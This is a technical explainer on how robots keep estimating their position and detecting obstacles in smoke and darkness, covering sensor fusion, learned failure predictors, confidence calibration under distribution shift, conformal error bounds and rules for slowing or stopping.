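The weighting by direction needs no site-specific eigenvalue threshold because it depends on the proportions of the labels, not the number of points. But it can fail in the same way as the tests in the last section. In the smoky corridor, 504 of the 704 points lie ahead of the robot, which gives a forward confidence of about 4.3. The software also filters out airborne particles by their intensity, so whether smoke misleads the weighting depends on how many smoke points the filter misses.

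The 10% rule has a similar weakness. It works only if the earlier levels have already lowered the weight of the sensor that is wrong. At 1 metre a second, a lidar that measures no movement and has a 10% share makes the estimate fall behind by 10 centimetres every second, or a tolerable 20 to 40 centimetres before the software drops it. But in the corridor example the corrupted lidar had a share of 99.95%, so the rule would have dropped the radar.

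### Navigating by inertia

Classical inertial navigation adds up accelerations to get speed, and speeds to get position. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared therefore grows into a position error of 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Super Odometry's network predicts velocity directly from patterns in the inertial data, such as the rhythm of a walking robot. A constant velocity error of 0.1 metres per second still adds up to 6 metres after a minute, but the position error grows in proportion to time rather than to its square.

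Zhao and colleagues trained the network on more than 100 hours of data from drones, cars, legged robots and handheld devices. They report that its position error was on average 35.5% lower than the second-best network's. Their listed errors show that they compared it with AI-IMU, which was second best only for cars. Compared with the second-best network for each type of machine, its error was about 30% lower on average and about 11% lower for drones.

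The network also keeps learning while the robot moves. As long as the camera and lidar work, the software uses their position estimates as training data to adjust a small set of additional parameters to the way the robot moves. In one test, 45 seconds of clear air were enough to adapt a network trained on a small ground vehicle to a full-size off-road one. Without this adjustment, the network performed worst of the four versions tested on the larger vehicle.

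In rescue work, a robot of an unfamiliar type that starts its mission inside the smoke therefore has no reliable data to learn from. If smoke corrupts the lidar estimate before the software lowers that estimate's weight, the network is also trained on wrong movements just before the robot has to rely on it.

### How Super Odometry performed

To test the switching, the team covered the sensors with cardboard during a 600-second run. Blocking the lidar's view to the sides cut its weight for sideways movement to 60% and raised the camera's to 40%. Blocking the front and back did the same for forward movement. With the lidar fully covered, its weight was 10% in every direction and the camera's was 90%. When the team later blocked the camera, the lidar's weight returned to more than 90%. The largest position error in the run was 0.184 metres.

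The published confidence formula can't explain the drop to 10% in every direction, because its six values always add up to 6. Some other check must have detected the covered lidar. Cardboard is easier to detect than smoke, because it stays in place and lets no good points through.

In a longer test, a legged robot walked 2,966 metres around the Carnegie Mellon campus in about 46 minutes. The route included more than 13 kinds of difficulty, including dark staircases, glass corridors, white walls, lens flare and dense smoke. The final position estimate was off by 0.2 metres, less than 0.01% of the distance, even though the software never corrected its drift by recognising a place it had already visited. The result is impressive for the whole route, but it is weak evidence of how well the system handled the smoke, because a small error at the end can hide larger ones on the way, as it did for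 X-ICP in the Swiss mine.

In a smoke test, people drove the off-road vehicle in figures of eight between dense smoke and clear air. The weights shifted smoothly from lidar to the inertial network each time the vehicle entered the smoke, and back each time it left. The same happened on open, flat ground, where lidar measures correctly but doesn't constrain the position. Zhao and colleagues show the path and a very noisy map but give no position errors. They left the smoke recordings out of their comparison with other systems because all the others had failed. The test therefore supports the claim that the software keeps running and produces a plausible path in smoke, but it doesn't establish how accurate that path is. The team says the system can run for up to a few minutes with no working camera or lidar.

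### Excluding the estimate that disagrees

Super Odometry lowers a sensor's weight mainly on the basis of that sensor's own data. In their decentralised study, which used the tape-measured 26-metre path, Mukherjee and colleagues instead compared complete position estimates. Their robot calculated five: one from lidar odometry, and four from radar odometry with one, two, four and six radars. The software then worked in four steps.

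1. One filter combines all five estimates, and five more filters each leave out one.
2. The software measures how far the result of each of these five lies from the joint estimate.
3. It computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the five distances, and keeps only filters whose distance lies between (μ + σ)/K and μ + Kσ. K is a tuning constant greater than 1.
4. It averages the results of the remaining filters, weighted by their reported precision.

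The lower limit removes the filters that agree best with the joint estimate, which makes sense if the joint estimate is contaminated. Suppose all four radar estimates correctly put the robot at 10 metres, smoke makes the lidar estimate 0, and the filters take simple averages. The joint estimate is then 8 metres. Leaving out one radar estimate gives 7.5 metres, which is 0.5 metres from the joint estimate. Leaving out the lidar gives the correct 10 metres, which is 2 metres from it.

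The five distances have a mean of 0.8 metres and a standard deviation of 0.6. With K = 2.5, the limits are 0.56 and 2.3, so only the correct filter remains. With K = 3, they are 0.47 and 2.6, so all five remain and the robot is back at 8 metres. With K = 1.5, no filter remains. Doubling the lidar's error would double all the distances and both limits, so in this simplified case the outcome depends only on K, not on the size of the error.

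The method also assumes that the estimates are independent, but all four radar estimates use the front radar. If that radar produces ghosts, the errors will tend to agree, and the lidar will look like the faulty sensor.

The results in clear air suggest that excluding inconsistent estimates helps. Measured against lidar odometry, the error was 2.99 metres when a single filter combined everything and 2.17 metres with the team's method, a reduction of about 27%. Using six radars gave an error of 3.98 metres. But the front radar alone had an error of 0.97 metres, less than half that of the team's method, even though one of the five inputs was the lidar odometry itself.

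The team repeated the drive in dense and in light artificial smoke. Lidar odometry failed, but the combined path, which now mostly followed the radar, stayed near the taped route. The team reported these results only as plots, so there is no error figure to compare with the 2.17 metres.

### Choosing between sensors for each obstacle

A robot also needs to locate obstacles, and for this it can choose a sensor separately for each direction or small volume of space. The EU project SmokeBot developed a robot of this kind for fire brigades to use in situations such as tunnel fires. It combined a 3D radar, a pair of thermal cameras and gas sensors, and the team demonstrated a prototype at a firehouse in Dortmund, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

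*Radar and LiDAR Sensorfusion in Low Visibility Environments*, by Fritsche, Kueppers and colleagues, describes an early fusion rule from the project. The radar rotated 2.5 times a second and reached about 15 metres. If the lidar and radar distances in a given direction nearly agree, the software keeps the lidar distance, which is more precise. If the lidar distance is clearly shorter, smoke is probably in the way, and the software uses the radar distance. It also uses the radar distance if the lidar distance is clearly longer, which can happen when the laser passes through a metal mesh. It keeps lidar points beyond the average radar distance in the current scan without checking them.

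The proportion of points that the software replaces because their lidar distances are short can also be used to detect smoke quickly. The proportion rose when the team ran a fog machine in a yard for ten seconds. It rose again when they drove the robot up to a hedge, because the radar couldn't detect the hedge and the software deleted it from the scan as if it were fog.

Fritsche and colleagues defend the deletion because smoke in front of an open space would look the same. They are right when the scan is used to estimate position, since losing a few real points does little harm. But to avoid collisions, the robot should keep every point that might be solid, so a single cleaned scan can't serve both purposes well.

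The fusion method in Starr's *Rangefinding in Fire Smoke Environments* preserves more of the uncertainty. It combines thermal stereo with a spinning lidar and divides space into small cubes. It uses evidential theory, in which some of a sensor's evidence about a cube can count towards "unknown" rather than "occupied" or "free". The theory combines two sensors by multiplying their evidence, discarding contradictory combinations and rescaling the rest. Starr also models lidar echoes that smoke has strongly weakened separately from the others.

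Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lidar echo comes from smoke, while thermal stereo sees through the same cube and assigns 0.7 to free and 0.3 to unknown. If the software treats the echo as normal, with 0.8 for occupied and 0.2 for unknown, the combined evidence is 0.55 for occupied and 0.32 for free, so the smoke is treated as an obstacle. If the software identifies the echo as weakened and assigns 0.2 to occupied and 0.8 to unknown, the result is 0.07 for occupied and 0.65 for free. The remaining 0.28 stays unknown, which a planner can treat with caution.

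Starr tested the system in clear air and several levels of smoke, and reports that it performed better than either sensor alone. Like any thermal system, it would work poorly where everything is the same temperature.

More recent work tries to avoid using lidar. *3D Thermal Perception for Autonomous Navigation in Visually Degraded, Unstructured Environments* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon thesis, develops off-road navigation with thermal stereo. *FIReStereo* provides more than 200,000 thermal stereo samples from 16 drone flights and similar recordings at four locations. Most of the smoke came from training smoke pots, but at one location it came from a prescribed fire, a rare source in this field.

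### Evidence from the Subterranean Challenge

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge is the closest thing to a field trial of these ideas, because the robots had to work on an unfamiliar course with smoke, dust, darkness and bare walls. Zhao and colleagues' team used Super Odometry and came first in the tunnel event, second in the urban event and fourth in the final, held in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, where four of its robots covered about 600, 500, 445 and 112 metres.

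The ranking depended on finding hidden objects, so it measures odometry only indirectly. Still, it helps to show which sensors teams could rely on. Darkness limited the cameras, and smoke corrupted both camera and lidar data. Zhao and colleagues left satellite and thermal data out of all their experiments, so their robots managed with lidar, cameras and inertial sensors. The motion-triggered smoke may have been too brief to test a long period without lidar.

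In the failure that the team describes in most detail, a drone lost a propeller blade in flight, hit the walls and at one point turned through 1,800 degrees in 3 seconds. At that speed, a lidar that takes a tenth of a second per scan would turn through 60 degrees during each one, badly distorting the scan, and the camera images would also blur. The drone's controller used the odometry directly, so an error in the position estimate could have caused a wrong correction and made the spin worse. The estimate stayed usable through 106 seconds of this, and the drone landed safely.

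The account comes from the team that built the system, but lidar and inertial sensors still seem a sound choice for a robot's main equipment underground, since the winning CERBERUS team also relied on lidar. The evidence for radar in smoke comes from other experiments.

### When the fallbacks fail

Radar can hold a position in zero visibility, at least in a small space. Torchalla, Schnaubelt and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Multisensor Fusion for Reliable Mapping and Navigation in Degraded Visual Conditions*, drove a tracked rescue robot through an S-shaped corridor of 4 by 2 metres filled with fog. A cheap radar on a rotating mount produced 80 to 90 false points for every 100 true ones, by the paper's definition of the outlier rate. Their software therefore reduces the weight of each point as its mismatch r with the map grows:

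w = (μc² / (μc² + r²))²

Here c sets how much mismatch the software tolerates, and μ starts large, so nearly all points count, then shrinks with each iteration. When μc² reaches 1, a point with a mismatch of 0.1 keeps 98% of its weight and one with a mismatch of 2 keeps 4%. In simulated rooms, this method's position errors were about a third as large as those of ordinary matching.

The radar map in fog resembled the one in clear air, but the team could only assume that the accuracy was similar, because the lidar was useless as a reference in fog. Without fog, the final radar position was on average 2 centimetres from the lidar's. In one of those runs, the heading was 17 degrees off at the end, because several orientations fitted the sparse points about equally well. After another 10 metres, an error of that size would put the robot about 3 metres to one side. An open door was also missing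 from the radar map, probably because the radar detected the top of the frame, and a rescue robot could lose its exit that way.

Drift limits inertial sensors more than their surroundings do. *Robust Thermal-Radar-Inertial SLAM for Fireground Environments*, a project with Singapore's civil defence force, includes one remedy, the zero-velocity update. When the software detects that the device is still, it resets the estimated speed to zero, so that a speed error can't keep adding to the position error. The project has not published results. The method suits a walking firefighter, whose boot is still for a moment at every step, but not a drone, which never stands still in flight.

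A robot could also stop occasionally for the same reason. That would slow it further, and the technology writer Dormehl already thought SmokeBot was probably too slow for the most urgent rescues. The project's leader, Achim Lilienthal, said at the time that its sensors were too heavy for drones.

Combining sensors helps less when they fail for the same reason. If a camera and a lidar each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail at once 0.01% of the time. If the same smoke causes all the failures, that rises to 1%. Adding a radar avoids this shared failure because smoke doesn't affect it. But heat can shift the inertial sensor's zero point while hot smoke saturates the thermal camera, and a smooth tunnel wall gives both radar and lidar few features to match along its length. Zhao and colleagues add that their system depends heavily on accurate calibration and synchronised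 clocks, and an error in either affects every sensor at once.

The SmokeBot radar experiments, which Ladstaedter and colleagues cite as an example of work in cold smoke, could not reveal combinations that involve heat. The fog-machine tests by Mukherjee, Torchalla and their colleagues could not reveal them either, because the hardware stayed cool.

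## Learning to predict one's own perception errors

The checks described so far test for faults that engineers anticipated, such as a falling point count or two sensors that disagree. Perception software also fails in ways they did not anticipate. For example, a camera-based obstacle detector may report a hole in a wet floor because the floor reflects the ceiling. Introspective perception adds a second model that takes the same raw input as the main perception system and predicts whether the main system will get it wrong. This second model is an ordinary classifier trained on the main system's past errors.

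A failure predictor can accept an unusual image that is easy to interpret and reject a familiar one that is hard, whereas a one-class monitor learns only what healthy data look like and flags anything unusual.

### Predicting bad depth maps in a forest

In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on a small drone that flew among trees with a single forward-facing camera. The main system estimated depth from how the image changed as the drone moved, then built a local 3D map and checked 78 possible 5-metre paths for collisions.

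To train the predictor, the team needed to know when the map was wrong, and labelling hours of video by hand was impractical. While collecting data, they mounted a stereo camera beside the single one and treated its depth measurements as correct. Each image's score was the fraction of paths that the main system classified correctly as safe or unsafe. If the system matched the stereo camera on 70 of the 78 paths, the score was 0.90. The team gathered 60,000 images in summer and winter and used 50,000 for training. They kept continuous sequences together so that near-identical frames didn't end up in both the training and the test data.

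The predictor consists of two neural networks, one for the current image and one for the motion between recent frames. A simpler model turns their combined output into a failure score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds 0.5, the drone abandons its planned path for three seconds and moves sideways, up or down. It does not turn, because rotation is a common cause of bad depth estimates from a single camera. Moving also changes the view, which may avoid the glare that spoiled the last image.

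The team compared this score with the main system's own uncertainty, measured as the average variance of its depth estimates. They ranked the test images by each measure, discarded the least reliable ones and computed the depth error of the rest. The learned score was better at finding the unreliable images. It also worked for two other depth methods, including the least accurate one, whose own uncertainty was barely better than chance.

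Daftry and colleagues argue that an image can be recognised as difficult even when it can't be interpreted correctly. An overexposed frame, for example, is easy to spot, although no software can recover the trees in it. A variance calculated inside the main system depends on assumptions that fail in such a frame. A separate predictor can also raise an alarm before the main system has processed the image.

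The experiment supports only the claim that raw input works better than one rather crude form of the model's own uncertainty. The team expected a combination of the two to work better still.

Flying at 1.5 metres a second, the drone covered more than 1,000 metres on average, in about 11 minutes, before a pilot had to step in. The improvement over flying without the predictor was larger where the trees were denser. Some of the improvement may be due to the evasive movements, which the team designed by hand for known weaknesses of the camera. The predictor raised alarms at overexposed images, fast turns and open ground unlike anything in its training data. The team could not count false alarms and misses because the drone had no reference depth measurements on these flights.

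### Learning from a better sensor

Daftry's predictor gives one score for the whole image. A robot that has to steer around things also needs to know which part of the image is unreliable, and whether the error is a missed obstacle or an imaginary one. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, trained a network to predict this for small patches of the image. Their wheeled robot detected obstacles with a stereo camera and carried a Kinect depth sensor as a reference. For each point on the floor ahead, the software compared the two:

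| Stereo camera | Kinect | Label for the image patch |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | Correct, no obstacle |
| Obstacle | Obstacle | Correct, obstacle |
| Obstacle | Free | False obstacle |
| Free | Obstacle | Missed obstacle |

A 1.4-kilometre drive produced about 6 million patches, all labelled without human help. Only the training robot needs the extra sensor, because other robots with the same cameras can use the trained predictor. When Rabiee and Biswas grouped the errors it predicted, the main causes were glare or reflections, and the dark strip at the bottom of walls.

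They also estimated the predictor's own uncertainty by running each patch through the network 20 times, each time switching off a random half of the units in two of its layers, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. If the 20 answers vary widely, the prediction is doubtful. Keeping only the 70% of patches with the most consistent answers raised accuracy by about 6 points, to more than 96%.

The reference sensor limits what the predictor can learn. The Kinect works poorly in strong sunlight, and Starr and Lattimer found in tests that it gave poor results even in thin smoke. In thicker smoke, the stereo camera and the Kinect could both mistake a smoke cloud for an obstacle. Because they agree, the patch would be labeled "correct, obstacle", and the predictor would learn that the stereo camera is reliable in smoke. A reference sensor that works in smoke would avoid this. A pair of thermal cameras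 seems a better choice than a small radar, which is too coarse to label individual patches.

Their later work, *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023), adds a way to label training data without a reference measurement for each point. A camera-based SLAM system follows distinctive points from image to image. Its estimate of where a point lies improves as the robot collects more views, so the later estimate can be used to calculate the error in an earlier match. The team checked the camera's motion estimates against lidar before using them for training. The trained network predicts the size of the matching error in each part of an image, and the SLAM software gives less weight to points where the predicted error is large.

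On a university campus, using the predictor raised the average distance between tracking failures from 357 to 621 metres and cut the position drift from 9.2% to 5.9% of the distance travelled. On KITTI, a standard set of road recordings with few difficult scenes, the drift was 0.77% with or without the predictor. The network learned, for example, to mark the corners of the robot's own shadow as unreliable, because they look sharp but move with the robot. It did worse on two simulated routes with fast turns, where rejecting unreliable points left too few to track the camera.

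### Uncertainty from the main model itself

A neural network can also supply its own uncertainty, without a second model. The simplest source is softmax, the formula that turns a network's raw scores z for the possible answers into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in answer i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

If a network that chooses only between "wall" and "door" gives "wall" a score of 4 and "door" a score of 1, the softmax formula converts those scores to 95% confidence in "wall". The formula depends only on the difference between the scores and has no option for "neither", so the two confidences add up to 100% even when the picture shows only smoke.

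An ensemble is several copies of a network, each trained from a different random start. Their answers should agree on images like those in the training data and differ elsewhere. Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with one network. Both methods need several passes per image, and copies trained on the same clear images may make the same mistake in smoke.

An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each answer. With K possible answers, the usual formula for the uncertainty is

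u = K / (K + total evidence)

If the possible answers are wall, door and person, 17 units of evidence for "wall" and none for the others give an uncertainty u of 3/20, or 0.15. With no evidence at all, u is 1. With 20 units for each answer, u is only about 0.05, although the three answers are equally likely. The network can therefore distinguish an ambiguous scene from one for which it has no evidence, much as Starr's fusion method kept "unknown" apart from "occupied" and "free". The weakness is that the network also produces the evidence, and a network trained only on clear images is not guaranteed to output zero evidence for smoke.

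Out-of-distribution scores measure how far an input lies from the training data, for example by its distance from the nearest training images in the network's internal representation. Rabiee and Biswas point out that these scores don't capture noise in familiar data, such as a shadowed area in an ordinary street where depth is hard to tell.

They also compared their failure predictor with an ensemble of three networks and with dropout, using a learned depth estimator in a driving simulator. A pixel counted as a failure if its estimated depth was off by more than a metre. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. All the networks were trained in the simulated city, but none were trained on data from the neighbourhood.

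| Method | City | New neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble, tuned | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Ensemble, untuned | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Dropout, tuned | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Dropout, untuned | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The tuning adjusts one number, the assumed noise of each network's output, to fit the errors on the training data. Without it, the methods flagged almost nothing in the new neighbourhood. Their scores of 0.49 are misleadingly high, apparently because they average the results for failures with those for correct pixels.

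With tuning, the ensemble beat the failure predictor in both places, and by more in the unfamiliar one. This goes against the broad version of Daftry's argument. The predictor did better on a measure of how closely the distribution of predicted errors matched that of the real errors. It also ran in 17 milliseconds, compared with 245 for the ensemble, and used 17 megabytes of memory instead of 222, which matters on a small robot.

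### Why calibration on clean data breaks

Engineers usually correct an overconfident network with temperature scaling. They divide all its scores by a number T, which they choose so that its confidences match its accuracy on a set of labelled images. This changes the network's confidences but not its answers.

Suppose a network chooses between two answers whose scores typically differ by 4.4 in clear air, where it is right 90% of the time. Dividing by T = 2 shrinks the difference to 2.2 and gives a confidence of 90%, which matches the accuracy. In smoke, the difference falls only to 3.6 while the accuracy drops to 60%, so the same T gives a confidence of 86%. Matching the accuracy in smoke would take a T of about 8.9, which would lower the confidence in clear air to 62%. No single T suits both conditions, and an engineer with only clear images cannot find the T that smoke requires.

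*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) made it widely known that temperature scaling often fails even under moderate distribution shift. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues found the same with much newer networks in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). They tested 16 pretrained image networks, each with a simple classifier attached, on satellite photographs with simulated cloud, which hides the scene much as smoke does. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third of five cloud levels and 15% at the fifth. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.04 to between 0.32 and 0.82 at the fifth level, nearly always because the networks were overconfident.

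No classifier could do well under complete cloud cover, but a trustworthy one would report low confidence. Temperature scaling on 400 clean images made almost no difference. For networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the expected calibration error (ECE) at the third cloud level was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped somewhat at that level but raised the ECE for one network at the fifth. A Gaussian process classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

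Lehmann and colleagues also tested abstention, the usual way to use confidence. They dropped the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved. The gain shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened, because many of the wrong answers had high confidence. The ranking of the 16 networks by calibration on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud.

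A larger study had more encouraging results. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a different hospital scanner or country. Ensembles improved calibration throughout, and fine-tuning a large pretrained network gave better calibration than training from scratch. For single models, the best method was to add to the calibration set a few images unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textures. This often worsened calibration on ordinary images, but a robotics team with no smoke recordings could try it. The two studies may have had different outcomes because a new scanner changes how an image looks, while cloud removes the content.

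Some detectors stay calibrated in bad conditions. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The three detectors from the YOLO family kept an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02 or less in every condition, while DETR's ECE rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night and Faster R-CNN's rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain.

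A low ECE does not show that a detector finds most pedestrians, because ECE covers only the objects the detector reports, and a missed pedestrian has no confidence score. The smallest YOLO detector found 45% of the people in clear daytime scenes and 25% at night, while its ECE improved slightly, from 0.016 to 0.014.

### Error bounds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction treats the perception system as a black box and uses its errors on a calibration set (examples with known answers) to bound its future errors.

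Suppose a robot's depth estimator has been off by these amounts, in centimetres, on 19 calibration images:

2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 21, 34

To get a limit that holds 90% of the time, the engineer takes the error at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, in the sorted list. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th error is 21 centimetres. If the estimator puts a wall at 3 metres, the robot can assume the wall is between 2.79 and 3.21 metres away.

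The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places it is no larger than the 18th-smallest calibration error, which gives 18/20, or 90%. This is true however the errors are distributed and however good the estimator is, though a bad estimator produces a wide limit.

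The 90% is an average over everything the robot encounters, so the limit may hold far less often in some places than in others. The argument also requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new image with any calibration image would not change the statistics. Smoke breaks this condition. If the estimator mistakes a cloud 1 metre away for the wall at 3 metres, the error is 200 centimetres, far beyond the largest in the list. If every smoky image is like this, the 21-centimetre limit holds 0% of the time, but the software still reports it as a 90% limit.

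Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured such a lapse in a related method, conformal risk control. It sets a detector's confidence threshold so that the expected share of missed objects stays within a budget α. The threshold is the highest one that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration images and R is the average share of objects missed in them. With 99 images and a budget of 20%, suppose a threshold of 0.3 misses 22% of objects and a threshold of 0.2 misses 18%. The left side is 0.228 for the first and 0.188 for the second, so the rule chooses 0.2.

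They applied this to a ready-made YOLO detector. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, well over the 20% limit. On photographs of bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25% in fog. Calibrating separately for each type of weather kept the misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. Calibrating separately for night also met the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The guarantee covers only misses, so a detector can meet it and still raise too many false alarms to be useful on a robot.

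Recalibration also could not bring the miss rate down to 10%, because the detector could not find 11% to 18% of the objects at any threshold. It requires the robot to know which condition it is in, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from camera images alone. In a smoky building, comparing lidar with radar might identify the condition.

In an unfamiliar condition, the guaranteed limit on misses can rise by up to the total variation distance between calibration and test data, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). At a distance of 0.3, a 20% limit can rise to about 50%. At a distance of 1, which dense smoke could approach, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. In practice, nobody knows the distance without data from the smoke.

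### When the failure predictor has never seen smoke

A failure predictor is itself a learned model, so it can also be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions. In a hypothetical example, an obstacle detector fails on 10 of every 100 clear images, and the predictor catches 85% of those failures, leaving an average of 1.5 undetected. In smoke, the detector fails on 80 of every 100 images. If the predictor mistakes smoky patches for the plain white walls it has learned to accept, it might catch only 20% of the failures and miss 64, more than 40 times as many as in clear conditions.

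Rabiee and Biswas acknowledge that their predictor can err on unfamiliar data, but they are optimistic partly because its task is easier than the main system's. For example, noticing that an image is too dark is easier than estimating depth from it. This is plausible if the training data included similar darkness. But the networks in the cloud experiment remained confident on images that showed almost nothing. The comparison is imperfect because those networks were never trained to recognise missing information, though a predictor trained without smoke would be in a similar position.

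The second is that robots can keep collecting errors wherever they work, so that few conditions remain unfamiliar. This suits a delivery robot on a campus, where a route planner can also use the predictions to avoid places where the camera tends to fail. It suits a rescue robot less well, because the robot usually enters a given burning building only once and has little chance to learn from its errors there.

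In the simulator, the F1 score fell modestly in a new place, from 0.69 to 0.65. Averaging three failure predictors, which might have made them more cautious in unfamiliar places, caught slightly more of the failures but lowered the F1 score to 0.64. However, the new place was another simulated residential area, not a new kind of degradation. Daftry's predictor did flag open ground it had never seen, but that is one example the team picked out. Neither group tested smoke. A proper test would be to train the predictor on data without smoke, drive the robot into smoke, and count the failures the predictor misses.

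Recent versions of the idea use vision-language models to supervise robot arms. *FPC-VLA* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) adds one that evaluates the gripper's planned movements and corrects those likely to fail. In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model revises its judgement several times and keeps the version in which it is most confident. That selection depends on model confidence, the kind of signal that became unreliable under cloud.

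A failure predictor can also go out of date without any change in the surroundings. If engineers retrain the main system, its errors change, but the predictor keeps predicting the old version's errors until they retrain it too.

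## Choosing cautious actions when perception is doubtful

A robot that detects a perception problem still has to respond to it. Its options, from least to most cautious, are to slow down, move to get a better view, take another route, ask for help, retreat or stop.

### How fast a robot can safely drive

Suppose a robot is moving at speed v when its sensors detect an obstacle. It covers a distance of vt before the brakes act, where t is its reaction time, and another v²/(2a) while it brakes with a deceleration of a. Together, the two distances must fit within d, the range up to which the robot can trust its sensors:

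vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a trusted range of 5 metres allows a top speed of about 3.6 metres a second. If smoke cuts the range to 1 metre, the limit falls to about 1.2 metres a second.

The trusted range is much harder to determine than the other two quantities. It also depends on what might be in the way, so a robot that may come across a casualty in dark clothes has to use the range for dark objects.

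If the obstacle is moving, the robot needs more room. *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022), a paper on software for proving that moving machines are safe, includes a stricter rule that lets the robot steer or accelerate only if it can stop before it hits any visible obstacle and before it leaves the area that was visible when it decided. Otherwise it must brake. At 2 metres a second, the robot in the example takes 1.5 seconds and 2 metres to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second covers 2.25 metres in that time, so the robot has to detect them from at least 4.25 metres away.

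Slow software limits a robot's safe speed, as slow brakes do. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a robot whose vision-language model takes about 3 seconds to interpret its surroundings out to 4 metres. With brakes like those in the example, it could drive at 1.2 metres a second, but a single misreading could then cause a collision. Its speed limit is 0.35 metres a second, which gives it time for three readings before it reaches an obstacle at the edge of its range. Three readings are much safer than one if their errors are independent, but smoke could cause errors in all three.

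### When the risk justifies stopping

The speed rule assumes that the robot will detect every obstacle within the trusted range. If there is a probability p that it will fail to do so and crash, continuing has an expected cost of p times the cost of a crash. The robot should continue only if this is less than the cost of stopping:

p < cost of stopping / cost of a crash

If a crash is 50 times as bad as a stop, stopping is the better choice once the probability of a crash exceeds 2%. This rule comes from weather forecasting, where it determines when a forecast justifies precautions. *GenCast* (2023) credits it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977).

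The probability of a crash and the loss from stopping have to cover the same period. A 1% crash risk is below a 2% limit, but if the robot takes that risk every second, it has a 45% chance of crashing within a minute.

The rule also needs a calibrated probability. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) makes this explicit for icy roads. Suppose a monitor reports a 1% risk when the true risk is 10%. The robot continues because 1% is below the limit, and over 100 such decisions it crashes about ten times. Those crashes are as bad as 500 stops, whereas stopping every time would have meant only 100. If the monitor always understated the risk by a factor of ten, an engineer could lower the limit to 0.2%, but finding that factor takes data from real failures. Conformal error bounds used in a planner have the same weakness, because they too need calibration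 data from similar conditions.

The cost of a crash varies with the situation. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) multiplies the basic cost of a failure by

1 + 0.5V + U + 1.5P

where V is the speed, U the uncertainty of the sensors and P the closeness to an obstacle, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper uses the result to give serious errors more weight when training a failure predictor, but it could also adjust the limit for stopping. For a robot at full speed, with the noisiest possible sensor data and an obstacle 1 metre away, the multiplier is 3.7, which would lower the limit from 2% to about 0.5%. However, poor sensor data make a crash more likely, not more expensive. A planner that already includes them in p would count them twice.

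Some planners keep a wider distance from obstacles when the detector is less confident. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) reports that this can be dangerous. Detection confidence explained only 9.1% of the variation in risk, while the distance to the nearest obstacle explained 36.8%. A margin based on confidence alone would have been smallest for the closest and most dangerous type of object.

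### Slowing down and looking again

Tsai (2026), in *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, tested a speed limit on a small indoor robot. Polished floors and glass distort the infrared pattern that the robot's depth camera projects, which creates false obstacles and holes in its map. A neural network rates the reliability of each pixel from 0 to 1. Pixels rated below 0.3 aren't used to mark space as occupied or free, and the robot doesn't enter unknown space. When more than 40% of pixels are rated below 0.3, the robot's top speed drops from 0.5 to 0.15 metres a second.

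In severe glare, the robot completed 96 of 105 runs and had one collision when it used a better map and a speed limit. With a standard mapping method and no speed limit, it completed 28 of 98 and had 14 collisions. Most of the improvement probably came from the better map, because the speed limit applied for only 3.5 seconds in each 10-metre run, or about half a metre of driving.

Slowing down lets the robot's camera take more images per metre travelled. At 30 images a second, it takes 60 per metre at the full speed of 0.5 metres a second and 200 at the lower speed. Each comes from a slightly different position, and some may avoid the reflection. Braking distance is hardly a reason to slow down at these speeds, since the robot could stop from full speed within about 30 centimetres with the reaction time and brakes of the earlier example.

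Tsai also tried a stricter filter that kept only high-confidence depth measurements. It missed 0.8% of the occupied cells in the map, compared with 1.8% for the main method, but it recognised only 41% of the free space, and the robot completed only 55% of its runs.

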